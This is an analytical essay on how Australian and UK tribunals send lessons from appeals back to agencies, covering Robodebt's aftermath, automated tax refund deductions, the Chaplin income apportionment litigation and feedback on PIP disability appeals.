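Agency staff have to read what the tribunal publishes and act on it. In a study published in December 2024, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how well they did this in the months before the new tribunal opened. The study covered Comcare, the National Disability Insurance Agency, the Department of Home Affairs, and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services. Together, these four agencies accounted for about 96% of tribunal applications in the 11 months to May 2024. Investigators reviewed internal documents and conducted 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff. They did not interview applicants or examine their applications, so the study is better evidence of what procedures existed than of whether those procedures worked.

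Services Australia's procedures had improved a lot on paper since 2017. One of its branches checked each incoming ruling for systemic implications before passing it on, and staff could search outcomes by keyword. All four agencies had written procedures for deciding whether to appeal. But good practice was often limited to individual teams. For example, one division of Home Affairs reported twice a year on why the tribunal had sent its decisions back, with recommendations for training and policy, but the department had no equivalent report covering all its work.

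The agencies did not analyse settled cases. This was a serious gap for second reviews of Centrelink decisions, because up to 81% of them settled. At that rate, fewer than one in five could end in a ruling to learn from.

The 81% can't be read as an error rate, because the Ombudsman could not establish why so many cases settled. Services Australia said that its advocates explained the issues in more detail at second review, and that applicants often spoke to a legal aid lawyer and learned what evidence they needed. A settlement could therefore result from a faulty calculation, new evidence such as a payslip, or an agreement to repay part of a valid debt. Unless someone records the reason, programmers can't tell what, if anything, to correct in the system.

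Agencies can also learn from appeals that are withdrawn or settled. Home Affairs found that some citizenship applicants dropped their cases once officials properly explained the refusal, and the Ombudsman suggested giving people that explanation at the outset. At the disability agency, some people had appealed only to fix errors that internal review had left in their support plans. The agency has since proposed to analyse why cases settle, and Services Australia was setting up a trial to track settlements and withdrawals.

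### Comcare's shrinking caseload

The Ombudsman found the most developed system at Comcare. When a ruling arrives, staff meet to discuss what it means for that case and for others. If Comcare has lost, its lawyers consider whether the workers' compensation scheme needs to operate differently. Staff enter any lessons in a register, which goes to the litigation and policy teams and to a committee that monitors litigation every month. The lawyers therefore have a way to pass rulings to the people who could change a policy, which Human Services lacked. But most of Comcare's tribunal cases settle before a ruling.

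Comcare credits its litigation strategy with cutting its open tribunal cases by 51%, from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in June 2023. The fall doesn't show that first decisions improved, because the number of open cases depends on how fast they close as well as on how many people appeal. The strategy aimed to settle disputes earlier and clear cases more than a year old, which could reduce open cases even if Comcare made as many bad decisions as before.

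The same goes for Comcare's target for the share of tribunal litigation that ends successfully. If Comcare settles its weak cases and takes only strong ones to a hearing, it will win more often without changing how it decides claims. Better evidence of better decisions would be a fall in new appeals per thousand decisions, provided appealing has not become harder, and a fall in the share of disputed decisions that Comcare changes by any route. The Ombudsman warned more generally that staff may massage a measure once it becomes a target.

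The 397 is hard to reconcile with tribunal figures in the same study, which show 1,322 workers' compensation cases open in May 2024 and more arriving than closing over the previous 11 months. Those figures may include cases against employers that run their own insurance, but they are a reason not to treat the 397 as a measure of the whole scheme.

### Paying for the other side's case

Settling early is humane and usually cheap, but it leaves doubtful points of law unresolved. The tax office's test case programme exists to resolve them by paying a taxpayer's reasonable litigation costs, sometimes including costs from before the case starts. To qualify, a case must involve uncertain or contested law that matters to a section of the public or an industry, and litigating it must be in the public interest. The office keeps a public register of the cases.

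A programme like this would have suited averaging very well, because the legal question was the same in thousands of cases and most recipients could not have paid for a court case over a debt of a few thousand dollars. But such a programme depends on the agency wanting the question answered. The May 2018 advice to keep averaging out of the public arena shows that at least one lawyer at Human Services did not want that.

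Agencies and the tribunal seldom used the other routes to an authoritative answer. For example, the old tribunal's president could refer a question of law to the Federal Court, but the tribunal told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that this had not happened in three financial years, because the legal conditions were hard to meet.

The Ombudsman recommended that agencies publish a commitment to learn from merits review, with concrete steps. The Department of Social Services promised a statement in early 2025. The disability agency promised to publish its additional steps by the end of June 2025. It also said it would ask the new panel for guidance on disputed parts of its legislation. That could matter more than a published commitment, which an agency can make without changing anything, because a panel ruling would give the agency's staff and later tribunal members a definite interpretation to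 apply.

### Two notices in 21 months

By the end of July 2026 Kyrou had issued two notices of systemic issues. In the same period the tribunal must have finished more than 100,000 cases. He has asked all members and staff to look out for patterns, and a written protocol gives examples, such as an agency that regularly misapplies the law or fails to follow the tribunal's orders. The history of the two notices makes it more likely that people who see one case at a time seldom recognise systemic faults than that such faults are rare.

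The 2024 notice concerned whether an agency should follow the tribunal's interpretation of a law in other cases until it is overturned. Kyrou noticed this issue himself after the Department of Social Services refused to apply a tribunal ruling on income apportionment, a dispute the department later won in the High Court. The Council decided against an inquiry and in May 2025 chose to write a position statement instead, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025).

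The Administrative Review Council published its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* in June 2026, 18 months after the notice. In it, the Council says that an agency that disagrees with a ruling can appeal, ask for a stay (which suspends the ruling), or pause other affected cases during an appeal. Otherwise, the Council expects the agency to apply the law as the court or tribunal has interpreted it.

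The Council asks more of agencies than the Act requires of tribunal members, who need only consider a guidance decision and can disregard an ordinary one. It has reason to, because an agency that disagrees with a ruling can apply its own view to thousands of people who have never heard of the ruling, while a member who disagrees affects one person and has to explain why.

### Automatic deductions from tax refunds

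The other notice concerns an automated system. When Services Australia believes it has overpaid a family, it tells the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) about the debt. If the family is later due a tax refund, the ATO's system takes some or all of it to pay the debt. By law, the tax commissioner "may" do this, which leaves room to consider the family's situation, but the system does not take it into account. Kyrou (2025) points out in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* that the system takes the refund even when Services Australia has agreed to let the family repay by instalments or pause repayment, which it can do when recovering the debt would cause severe hardship. The ATO told Kyrou that it had made about 185,000 of these deductions in 2023–24 and 156,000 in 2024–25.

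Some of the families applied to the tribunal, saying they had been counting on the refund for school or medical expenses. The Department of Social Services argued that the tribunal could not review the deduction because the tax commissioner had made it. When the tribunal moved cases to its tax division, the commissioner argued that no law allowed the tribunal to review the deduction at all. For some applicants, he reversed the deduction and paid the refund. They then withdrew, so their individual cases were corrected without a tribunal ruling.

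A tribunal registry employee noticed the pattern and reported it to the head of the area, who told Kyrou. The Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* credits a case brought by a taxpayer named McNair. Both accounts may be right, since one persistent applicant can draw attention to a pattern. An analyst who looked only at overturned decisions would probably have missed the fault, because the tribunal may have had no power to overturn these decisions and some applicants withdrew before it could rule.

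It is harder to say what the notice changed, because the ATO had started work before receiving it. In its public reply, the ATO (2025) said it had been working on the problem, and on remedying the effects on recipients, since May 2024. In July 2025, a month before Kyrou first wrote to the commissioner, it put instructions on its website for requesting a fresh decision. Four days before the notice, it acknowledged serious shortcomings in a letter to Kyrou.

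It did lead the Administrative Review Council to open an inquiry in November 2025. The terms of reference for the *ARC Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry* cover the use of automated decision-making. They also raise the more basic legal question of whether someone who has agreed to pay by instalments owes the entire debt when the ATO takes the refund. If not, some deductions may have been unlawful even if someone considered them carefully.

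A bill introduced in 2026 would allow merits review of certain deductions and let the government exempt groups of people, including on grounds of hardship, according to Andersen in Australia's *July 2026 Monthly Tax Update* (2026). The new review right would fill the gap that Kyrou described, so his notice probably had some influence on it. The same bill would resolve a similar conflict between discretion and software in the opposite way, by removing the discretion from the law on certain advance payments of benefits so that a computer can make the decision. That may be reasonable for an advance payment, but it shows that a government can make its software and legislation consistent by changing either one.

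Ten months after the notice, the Council was still working on its recommendations and the bill had not become law. If the deductions continued at the 2024–25 rate, the ATO made about 130,000 more in that time, though many will have caused no hardship.

The Council's other work has been slow too. The Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) lists three inquiries, all unfinished. According to the Council's news page, two of them examine the welfare and migration provisions enacted when the tribunal was set up, so only the third, on tax refunds, began with a fault in an agency's decisions. The Council also accepts reports from the public, including one in November 2025 about disabled people's access to advocates at the tribunal (*Meeting of ARC 24 November 2025*, 2025).

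The panel has been running since the tribunal's first year. Lawyers Weekly's *Administrative Review Tribunal one year on* reports that the panel has made decisions more consistent and should reduce the number of appeals. More consistent rulings would make it harder for an agency to excuse itself by citing disagreement among members, but they are not evidence that any agency has changed a rule. Neither of the two notices resulted from a panel decision.

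Kyrou says that Australia has not had another failure on the scale of Robodebt since the reforms, but it is too early to conclude much from that. The tribunal had existed for less than two years when he said it, and Robodebt ran for about four years before the government conceded that averaging was unlawful.

### Would an appeal have exposed the cancelled payments?

The fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of penalties for job seekers, is a harder test. As with the tax refunds, the software applied a fixed rule where the law gave officials a choice.

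The cancellations stopped three months before the new tribunal opened, so this fault does not show whether the new reporting duty helps expose such errors. It is unclear whether any job seeker's appeal to the old tribunal helped expose it. First-tier welfare rulings were not yet being published, so an outsider could not have searched them for the argument.

The volume of other cases alone would have made the pattern hard for the old tribunal to see. If one in 20 of the 964 affected job seekers had appealed, it would have received about 48 such cases in 27 months, or fewer than two a month, while it was finishing more than 900 Services Australia cases a month. The ATO's deductions affected far more people, but even so the new tribunal did not issue a notice about them until September 2025.

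Merits review could also have hidden the fault. Someone who had lost a payment would naturally argue that she had a good excuse for missing an appointment. If the tribunal agreed, it could restore the payment without asking whether anyone had considered the alternatives to cancellation. Even if it rejected her excuse, it could weigh those alternatives itself, because it was making the decision afresh. She would then get the consideration the law required, but the software would go on cancelling other people's payments without it.

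## Income apportionment: a department that disputed a tribunal ruling and won

Human Services kept quiet about the Robodebt rulings it disliked. In October 2024, however, the Department of Social Services announced that it disagreed with a tribunal ruling on how to recalculate old welfare debts and would keep to its own reading of the law. In June 2026 Australia's highest court decided that this reading was correct.

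The old debts came from income apportionment, a method Centrelink used from the early 1990s to 2020 to decide which benefit payments a person's wages should reduce.

### Which fortnight the wages belonged to

Until December 2020, wages reduced a person's benefit for the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" them. For most employees, that meant the fortnight in which they did the work. But a payslip often covered days in two benefit fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. In those cases, Centrelink spread the wages evenly over the pay period, so part of them counted in each fortnight. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report on the subject, found that the law let Centrelink spread wages within one benefit fortnight, but across two only if the person had regular hours and regular pay.

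His example is a casual worker whose payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days, seven in each benefit fortnight. She actually earned A$1,120 in the first fortnight and A$280 in the second. The table adds an invented benefit of A$400 a fortnight, from which the agency deducts half of any earnings above A$100.

| | Fortnight 1 | Fortnight 2 | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,120 | A$280 | |
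| Correct benefit | A$0 | A$310 | A$310 |
| Earnings after apportionment | A$700 | A$700 | |
| Benefit after apportionment | A$100 | A$100 | A$200 |

If Centrelink had paid her the correct A$310, apportionment would later have made it look as if she owed A$110. The method could also favour the recipient. Someone who earned A$400 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$150 of benefit, but would lose only A$100 if Centrelink split the wages evenly between the two, because the A$100 allowance would apply in both.

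Robodebt averaged yearly tax data, while apportionment used payslips that typically covered between a week and a month, so its possible errors were usually smaller. Anderson also concluded that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law on apportionment, but he did not accept that this was true of Robodebt.

*Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) traces apportionment in the department's software tools back to 2003. It cites a sampling exercise in which staff found apportionment in 399 of 420 recalculated debts, whether or not the recipient had reported accurately. The department therefore used apportionment routinely, not only when payslips were unclear.

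### How the fault came to light

In October 2020 Senator Rex Patrick asked Services Australia at a parliamentary hearing whether its method was lawful. Anderson cites a Guardian headline from the following month that refers to tribunal rulings casting doubt on the agency's methods. In February 2021 two tribunal decisions required the agency to recalculate debts. Appeals therefore helped to expose the fault, but very late.

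Anderson's account mentions no ruling against apportionment before 2020, though a first-tier member could have objected years earlier in an unpublished decision. It would not be surprising if nobody had. The median debt was A$330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, so most recipients had little money at stake. A recipient would also have had to reconstruct the calculation to find the error.

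Parliament amended the law for future payments from 7 December 2020, for reasons that also had nothing to do with appeals. Centrelink now counts wages when the employer pays them and spreads them over the pay period, so the law now permits something close to what the agency had been doing unlawfully.

This still left the old debts unresolved. The agencies handled the legal problem better than Human Services had handled Robodebt. They reported the problem to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, took outside advice and, from mid-2021, stopped deciding most of the affected cases. But they were very slow. Their lawyers disagreed about how to recalculate the debts, and the agencies did not tell the Ombudsman about the problem until early 2023, although his office had been investigating complaints about the delays since 2021.

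*Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) found that about 108,000 cases were waiting by August 2023. Most were possible debts that Centrelink had not yet assessed, but nearly 15,000 were requests for review. These requests had been waiting 427 days on average, against a target of 49.

The agencies also said they could not reopen debts that the tribunal had already decided, because its decisions were final. Someone who had appealed and lost could therefore be worse off than someone who had never appealed. Anderson accepted that there might be legal barriers to reopening these cases, but pointed out that the government could still pay compensation.

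Anderson had also recommended asking the Federal Court how to recalculate the debts. The agencies thought this might take 24 months and preferred to ask the Solicitor-General, who declined to advise until the agencies' existing lawyers had tried to agree. The agencies also said they would look for a test case. They found one, and the Federal Court ruled on it 23 months after Anderson published his recommendation.

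### Four rulings on one debt

Matthew Chaplin worked casual shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while receiving youth allowance. He reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, which the tribunal accepted was an honest mistake. In 2019, tax office data revealed the difference. Centrelink used apportionment to calculate a debt of A$911.98, which the department later recalculated as A$806.16.

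The dispute was about weeks like Monday 4 to Sunday 10 August 2014. Chaplin earned A$473.55 that week, and his employer paid him on Thursday 14 August. A new benefit fortnight began partway through the working week, on Thursday 7 August, and no surviving record showed which days he had worked.

The department wanted to count the money in the fortnight Chaplin received it. He argued that the department could not count it in either fortnight, because the department could not establish when he had earned it. In his *Appellant's submissions* (2025), filed in the High Court of Australia, his lawyers denied that this meant ignoring income. They argued that the department had the power to obtain records but did not use it until years later, when the timesheets no longer existed.

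| Ruling | How to count wages when nobody knows the days worked | Result for Chaplin |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal, first tier, January 2024 | Apportionment is lawful, but counting wages on receipt is not | Back to Centrelink for a new decision |
| Tribunal, second tier, August 2024 | In the fortnight in which the working week ended | Owes A$806.16 |
| Full Federal Court, July 2025 | In the fortnight of receipt (two judges to one) | Owes A$806.16 |
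| High Court, June 2026 | In the fortnight of receipt (unanimous) | Owes A$806.16 |

The first-tier ruling approved the department's old method, apportionment. By then the department had conceded that the method was unlawful, so it sought a second review of the decision.

Kyrou (2024), in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, explains that Chaplin, the department and the tribunal agreed to treat the second review as a test case because many other cases raised the same legal issues. Kyrou led the three-member panel, which rejected both sides' readings on 28 August 2024. The ruling is known as FTXB, after the pseudonym it gave Chaplin. The panel held that Chaplin earned each week's wages on the Sunday, when he became legally entitled to them, and that the Act did not permit the department's reading. In the example, the Sunday and the payday fall in the same benefit fortnight. Chaplin's total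 debt was the same under the panel's reading as under the department's.

Chaplin appealed to the Federal Court of Australia. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025), all three judges held that the tribunal was wrong about Sundays, because a casual employee normally earns wages as he does the work. Two of them found that the "first earned" rule could not be applied to wages earned on unknown dates. The department therefore had to use a more general instruction to work out income fortnight by fortnight, which allowed it to count the wages when Chaplin received them.

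The third judge, Kennett, dissented. He thought the law gave a single correct answer for each fortnight, which could not change because someone had lost a document. In his view, the department had to be positively satisfied that it had overpaid a person by a particular amount before demanding that amount back. The court dismissed Chaplin's appeal but ordered the department to pay his costs.

The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) reached the same result more directly. Its five judges held that the "first earned" rule itself covered these wages. The rule required officials to count income in the earliest fortnight in which they could be satisfied that the person had earned, derived or received it. The judges could not accept that Parliament meant officials to disregard money they knew someone had received just because they could not tell when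 he had earned it. They dismissed the appeal because the tribunal's mistake made no difference to the debt.

Apportionment was still unlawful. The government said the Federal Court had "re-confirmed" this, but the legal scholar Christopher Rudge points out in the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) that the department had already conceded the point and the court was not asked to decide it.

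### Whether the department should have waited

On 23 October 2024, long before either court ruled, the secretary of the Department of Social Services, Ray Griggs, said he remained confident in the department's interpretation. He paused most reviews and new debts until the Federal Court decided, except for people who had compelling personal reasons to want a decision and asked for one. The department would decide their cases using its own interpretation, tell them about the appeal and warn them that the amount might change. It would also finish reviews that people had requested before some work restarted in April 2024.

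The later judgments show why an agency should not automatically apply every tribunal ruling to everyone. If the department had done so, it would have gone back to apportionment in January 2024, switched to the Sunday rule in August and dropped that rule less than 11 months later, when three judges unanimously rejected it. Around 100,000 cases were waiting, so a legal error in one ruling could have led to thousands of wrong decisions.

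The department was also candid, which matters a great deal after Robodebt. It disclosed in the statement that a tribunal had rejected its method and that a court would review the question. Kyrou credited the secretary and his staff with good faith, and the secretary agreed that the effect of these cases on the tribunal's workload was of systemic importance.

But the department did not know in October 2024 that it would win. It was practising non-acquiescence, openly and on a small scale, against a panel the tribunal had assembled specifically to settle the point. One of the next three judges to consider the department's reading rejected it. An agency's confidence does not show whether its reading is right, and if the reading turns out to be wrong, the agency will have made unlawful decisions in the meantime.

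The question also reached the courts only because Chaplin appealed, with lawyers who had helped him without charge at the tribunal. The department responded by asking the court to uphold the debt on the department's own reading of the law. The Administrative Review Council's press release on the guidance that followed wrongly describes the agency as appealing. The department had already won its A$806.16, so it had little reason to appeal. If Chaplin had not appealed either, the department would have been disregarding a decision that no court was reviewing. It might have appealed or found another test case, but its October statement, made after Chaplin appealed, doesn't show whether it would have.

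The pause was proper under the Council's guidance, but the exception was not. The exception had a sensible purpose, because people needed an internal review decision before they could go to the tribunal. But the department could have applied the tribunal's reading in those decisions or asked for a stay of the ruling. Kyrou noted that a stay from March 2024 might already have applied, although a stay normally suspends a decision's effect and not its reasoning. The department should have resolved that uncertainty before relying on its own reading.

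Kyrou had led the panel whose ruling the department declined to apply, so he was not a neutral observer. He says he declares a conflict of interest and leaves the room whenever the Council discusses one of his notices.

### What the Resolution Scheme pays for

After the Federal Court judgment, the department's new secretary, Lye (2025), announced that assessments would restart. On 26 November 2025, 20 days after the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal, Parliament passed a law that retrospectively validates apportionment, which made much of the recalculation unnecessary. The law covers income from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020 and expressly excludes Robodebt averaging (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

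The same law created the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme. According to Lye (2026), people can apply if they have a debt that Centrelink raised before 5 December 2025 and apportionment may have affected it. The scheme makes one-off payments of up to A$600 for each eligible debt. Rudge and O'Donovan give the range as A$200 to A$600 and explain that the government based it on average differences found in sampling. The payment is therefore a substitute for recalculating the person's own debt.

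A flat payment has practical advantages. Many of the payslips and timesheets needed for an exact calculation no longer exist. The department estimates that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people between September 2003 and December 2020, with debts of about A$2.9 billion. Rudge's figures, which go back to the early 1990s, are 5.3 million debts worth A$4.31 billion, about 91% of it already repaid. Anderson had suggested waiving debts on a large scale, but warned that a waiver alone would not help people who had already paid.

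Rudge and O'Donovan call the payments inadequate for most debts, but judging by their own figures, the payments seem adequate for a typical debt. Recalculation on receipt reduced the total value of the sampled debts by about 7%, which would be A$23 on the median debt of A$330. Chaplin's debt fell by A$106. But the average includes people whose debts rose and people whose debts should have fallen by far more than A$600, and without recalculation nobody will know who they are. As Lye describes it, the scheme also offers nothing to people who were underpaid but never had a debt.

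Rudge and O'Donovan report that anyone who accepts a payment must in return release the Commonwealth from all liability, which they fear could prevent appeals against criminal convictions. Prosecutors have identified 159 people they prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts involved apportionment. The count leaves out the previous 15 years, and the 2025 law has no procedure for reviewing any of the convictions.

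## How UK benefit tribunals have tried to send lessons back to the department

Most British benefit appeals are about disability assessments, which people carry out with the help of software. These appeals are therefore better evidence of whether an agency learns about its errors than of whether it corrects its code. In Robodebt, a lawyer could find the fault in income averaging by reading one ruling. But when an assessor overestimates how far a claimant can walk, the ruling corrects a mistake about one person, and the Department for Work and Pensions has to compare many of the appeals it lost to tell whether assessors keep making that mistake.

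The main benefit in dispute is Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of a disability. It accounted for 61% of the benefit appeals lodged in January to March 2026, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). A health professional working for a private contractor questions the claimant and writes a report, which an official at the department uses to decide the claim. The claimant scores points for difficulty with everyday activities such as preparing food or washing, and the total determines the award. If the claimant appeals, the tribunal scores the claimant again from scratch.

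### The President's annual reports

Between 1998 and 2008, the President of the social security appeal tribunals reported each year on the standard of the department's decisions. The President was well placed to do this because individual panels saw only their own cases. But according to Thomas, Judge Robert Martin, the tribunal's President, told the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee in 2010 that he believed nobody in the department had listened to his conclusions and recommendations.

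Martin, the judge who wrote the reports, could not see everything that happened inside the department, and someone there may have changed a training course after reading one. But if officials had acted on the reports, they would have had good reason to tell him.

The annual reports stopped in the year that benefit appeals moved to the new First-tier Tribunal, possibly because of the move. An annual report is easy to ignore because it covers a year's worth of problems at once. Australia's tribunal president now reports each problem separately.

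### Officials who attend the hearing

A presenting officer puts the department's case at the hearing. She hears the claimant's answers and the panel's questions, so she can explain a defeat in much more detail than a written notice can.

But often no presenting officer attends. In 2014, Thomas described falling attendance as a recurrent concern. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), which the law reform charity JUSTICE wrote with the Administrative Justice Council, an advisory body, says the department "sometimes" sends an officer. It recommends that officers who attend report back on the evidence and the reasons for the decision.

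Officers whose job is to win may also be a poor source of information about their own side's mistakes. Thomas notes that in January 2014 the press reported that the Home Office had set its presenting officers a target of winning 70% of asylum appeals and rewarded them with gift vouchers. Feedback from benefit hearings, which involve a different department, seems to have a similar slant. The Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026) records that officials from the Department for Work and Pensions said in February 2025 that presenting officers give feedback, "especially on judicial decisions they question". This helps the department decide which rulings to appeal, but the department would learn more about where assessors go wrong from the rulings that its officers thought were right.

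### Summary reasons

In 2013 tribunal judges began adding a short summary of their reasons to decision notices. According to JUSTICE, the stated aim was to show the department where it might need to improve.

This is the only one of the three mechanisms that anyone credits with specific results. Analysts at the department studied a sample of summaries from appeals that claimants had won. The department said the project had led it to train decision-makers, review their guidance, look for trends and collect case studies. In July 2014 the Work and Pensions Committee welcomed the summaries but warned that the department had to use them effectively.

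The department was describing its own success, and it can review guidance without changing it. Guidance and training were still the right places to look, because a misleading sentence in the assessors' guidance can spread an error as widely as a wrong line of code.

In 2021 judges were still writing summaries, but the department told JUSTICE that the notices often contained too little information to explain why an appeal had succeeded, so it could not collect meaningful feedback from them. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that the project had demonstrated the value of collecting and analysing such feedback. Perhaps judges had started writing shorter summaries, or the analysts had moved to other work. The department did keep statistics on the main reason that PIP appeals succeeded, and JUSTICE could not see why it didn't do the same for other benefits.

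JUSTICE accepted that some notices contain more detail than others, but replied that the department could learn a lot from the scores alone. In a disability appeal, the notice lists the points the tribunal gave for each activity. The department already knows the original score, the claimant's condition and who carried out the assessment. From these records, it can work out which activities tribunals most often score higher, which conditions lead to the most successful appeals, and whether appeals succeed more often after assessments by certain assessors or contractors.

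Suppose the department compares 1,000 PIP appeals it has lost (the numbers here are invented). Tribunals raised the score for dealing with other people in 600 of them, and for managing treatment in 90. Analysts would then know to start with how assessors score dealing with other people. If most of the 600 cases came from one contractor, they would suspect its training. If the cases were spread evenly across contractors, the more likely cause would be the guidance that all assessors use, or a badly worded question in the assessment software.

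The points would not show which of these it was, so someone would still have to read the files. The points could also be misleading, because an activity that carries many points is more likely to lift a claimant over the threshold for an award. It will therefore appear more often in successful appeals even if assessors score it no worse than the others, though analysts can allow for that. JUSTICE seems to have had the stronger argument, because the department's complaint about missing reasons does not apply to the scores.

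Its report recommended that the department urgently analyse the notices, collect the reasons for every successful appeal and use them to improve its decisions. The report also described as "perhaps surprising" that a department spending so much on automation could not extract the information automatically.

### What the government told Parliament in 2023

In April 2023 the Work and Pensions Committee asked the department to commission research within three months on the cost and effectiveness of mandatory reconsideration, and to publish it. The research was to include practical recommendations for learning from the tribunal. The committee also wanted the department to check recordings of the original assessments, or at least a sample of them, when a tribunal had overturned the result. The committee's *Health assessments for benefits* (2023) includes the government's replies.

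The government neither agreed to nor rejected the research. It defended mandatory reconsideration as a way to resolve disputes early, and said the department was undertaking "a number of small-scale internal learning exercises" to see what it could learn from disputes. The department was also working on its "feedback loops", including reports from presenting officers, but this work was "still in very early development".

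Swann (2023), in *Health assessments for benefits*, an analysis for the Child Poverty Action Group, points out that this did not commit the department to any new research or to monitoring how often tribunals overturn the work of individual assessors or decision-makers. Swann lists similar recommendations from November 2014 and February 2018. It is odd to describe the work as in "very early development" when the department had said nine years earlier that it was already producing results.

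The more informative reply, about recordings, gives three main reasons why the department loses appeals: the claimant gives convincing oral evidence, the tribunal draws a different conclusion from the same evidence, or the claimant brings new written evidence to the hearing.

All three are plausible, but they cover only the hearing, not the assessment. A claimant who gives convincing oral evidence to a tribunal has usually spoken to an assessor already. She may have told the assessor the same things, and he left them out of his report. He may never have asked the question that would have brought them out, in which case the interview needs changing. Or she may have explained herself better the second time, and nobody did anything wrong. A recording of the assessment would often show which happened.

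The government did not say whether the department would check any recordings. It refused to record assessments by default, saying this could worry claimants who were discussing personal matters. That's a fair concern, though the committee had proposed letting people opt out. Claimants must still ask for a recording, so many lost appeals will have no recording to check.

### Feedback forms, databases and another review

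In its November 2025 report, *Addressing Disadvantage in the Administrative Justice System (AJS)*, a working group of the Administrative Justice Council recommends online forms on which claimants and their lawyers could describe how a wrong decision had harmed them and burdened other public services. The department would not have to run the forms, and researchers and policymakers could see the answers. The group suggests that the technology teams of large law firms might build the forms for free.

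The forms could reach people whom no tribunal notice covers, such as those who had a good case but gave up. But people would choose whether to respond, and the group accepts that the results would be anecdotal. Someone who lost her home after her benefit stopped can show a minister why errors matter, but she probably can't say which question in the assessment caused the error in her case.

The group was partly trying to motivate ministers and senior officials. People at its discussion event in March 2025 said it was hard to interest them because claimants appeal against only 7% of decisions and tribunals overturn only 3% of all decisions. The report of the event says that this 3% is about 90,000 decisions and that the department lost 66% of the cases heard.

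Neither percentage is an error rate, because many people drop out before a hearing. According to JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, by September 2020 the department had left 779,590 PIP awards unchanged after mandatory reconsideration, but claimants had lodged only 379,630 appeals. Some of those who did not appeal will have accepted that the department was right, but nobody knows how many.

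A second working group, which reported in March 2026, looked at how digital reform had changed the tribunals. People now submit close to 90% of benefit appeals online, and the tribunal service keeps the details in a structured database, so cases should be much easier to compare. But officials told the group that, after a PIP ruling, the department's administrative staff upload the decision letter by hand to the PIP computer system, then print it and post it to the claimant. The department had discussed automating this, but for now its staff handle each ruling as correspondence.

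The Administrative Justice Council also found that the tribunal service does not routinely record why people withdraw their appeals or why appeals lapse, a gap that Australian agencies have with their settled cases. The Council recommends collecting this information, sharing data securely with departments, and assessing whether AI could help departments spot systemic problems. Current language models could sort thousands of judges' short notices by reason at little cost, which largely answers the objection that they take too long to read. The models can't supply a reason that the judge left out, but comparing the points needs only a database.

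Benefits and Work reports that in January to March 2026 the tribunal finished 28,000 benefit appeals, 59% of them at a hearing, and that claimants won 60% of those hearings. The department therefore lost about 9,900 appeals in three months, which gave the tribunal plenty of cases to draw lessons from. The overturn rate in the previous quarter was similar, at 58%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025*.

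The feedback is also taking longer to arrive. In early 2026, people were waiting about eight months for an appeal. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026) shows that the tribunal received 55% more benefit appeals that quarter than a year earlier but finished only 9% more. An assessor who misunderstands a criterion may therefore repeat the mistake for most of a year before the first ruling arrives, and may have left by then.

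The newest proposal comes from a government review of PIP co-led by Stephen Timms, who chaired the Work and Pensions Committee when it made its request in 2023. The review announced its first recommendations in September 2026, according to *Timms Review recommends changes to 'stressful' PIP process* (McRae, 2026). One of them, in an annex to the Timms Review (2026), is to strengthen feedback so that lessons from reconsiderations and appeals reach every part of the PIP process and make assessors more accountable. The final report came out on 24 November.

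The review's proposals do not bind the government, which has yet to decide what to do with them (Campaign for Disability Justice, *The Timms Review*, 2026). The government plans a white paper in early 2027 and legislation later that year (McNiff, *One More Review*, 2026). Better feedback from appeals should not have to wait for legislation, since the tribunal already sends the department its decisions.

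### Why the lessons do not last

Thomas uses an idea from organisation theory to explain the problem. An organisation learns when someone notices that a result differs from what it intended, investigates on its behalf and finds out why, and colleagues then build the answer into their routines. If an official works out why appeals keep succeeding but neither the guidance nor the training changes, the department loses the lesson when she leaves.

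This fits the history fairly well. The President's reports interpreted many cases, but apparently nobody in the department made using that interpretation a routine. Individual presenting officers learn a good deal. The summary reasons got furthest because they reached training and guidance, but the department treated analysing them as a project rather than a routine, and by 2021 it was saying it could not learn much from the notices.

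The Home Office had similar trouble. In 2009 an inspector recommended that it analyse why it was losing immigration appeals, and four years later a parliamentary committee found that it had not fully done so. The committee proposed that whenever an appeal succeeded, the official who made the decision should be told and be able to discuss the reasons with a more experienced colleague. That would help the official, but someone would still have to notice when many officials were making the same mistake.

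Thomas thinks departments learn badly because their priority is to get through the volume of claims. Once they have made a decision, they stop regarding it as their concern and see the tribunal as a safety net. The assessment contracts that the government described in 2023 partly support this, because they let the department withhold part of a contractor's payment if the contractor repeatedly misses its targets for finishing assessments on time. The department also audits the quality of the contractors' advice.

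The theory works less well when the department does not accept that it made a mistake. If a tribunal gives a claimant more points on the same evidence, officials may think the tribunal was too generous. Thomas replies that the department and the tribunal should at least discuss why their decisions differ. If they disagree about what a legal test means, a binding ruling can settle it.

Thomas's argument may have influenced the later proposals, since he was a member of the working party behind the 2021 report. The report's similar conclusions are therefore not independent support for his.

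### Charging departments for the appeals they lose

If departments don't learn because their errors cost them little, one remedy is to make those errors cost more. Thomas describes a "polluter pays" scheme, where departments would help pay for appeals according to the share they lose. He wrote in 2014 that the government did not seem keen. In 2025 the Administrative Justice Council suggested that departments might contribute in the longer term.

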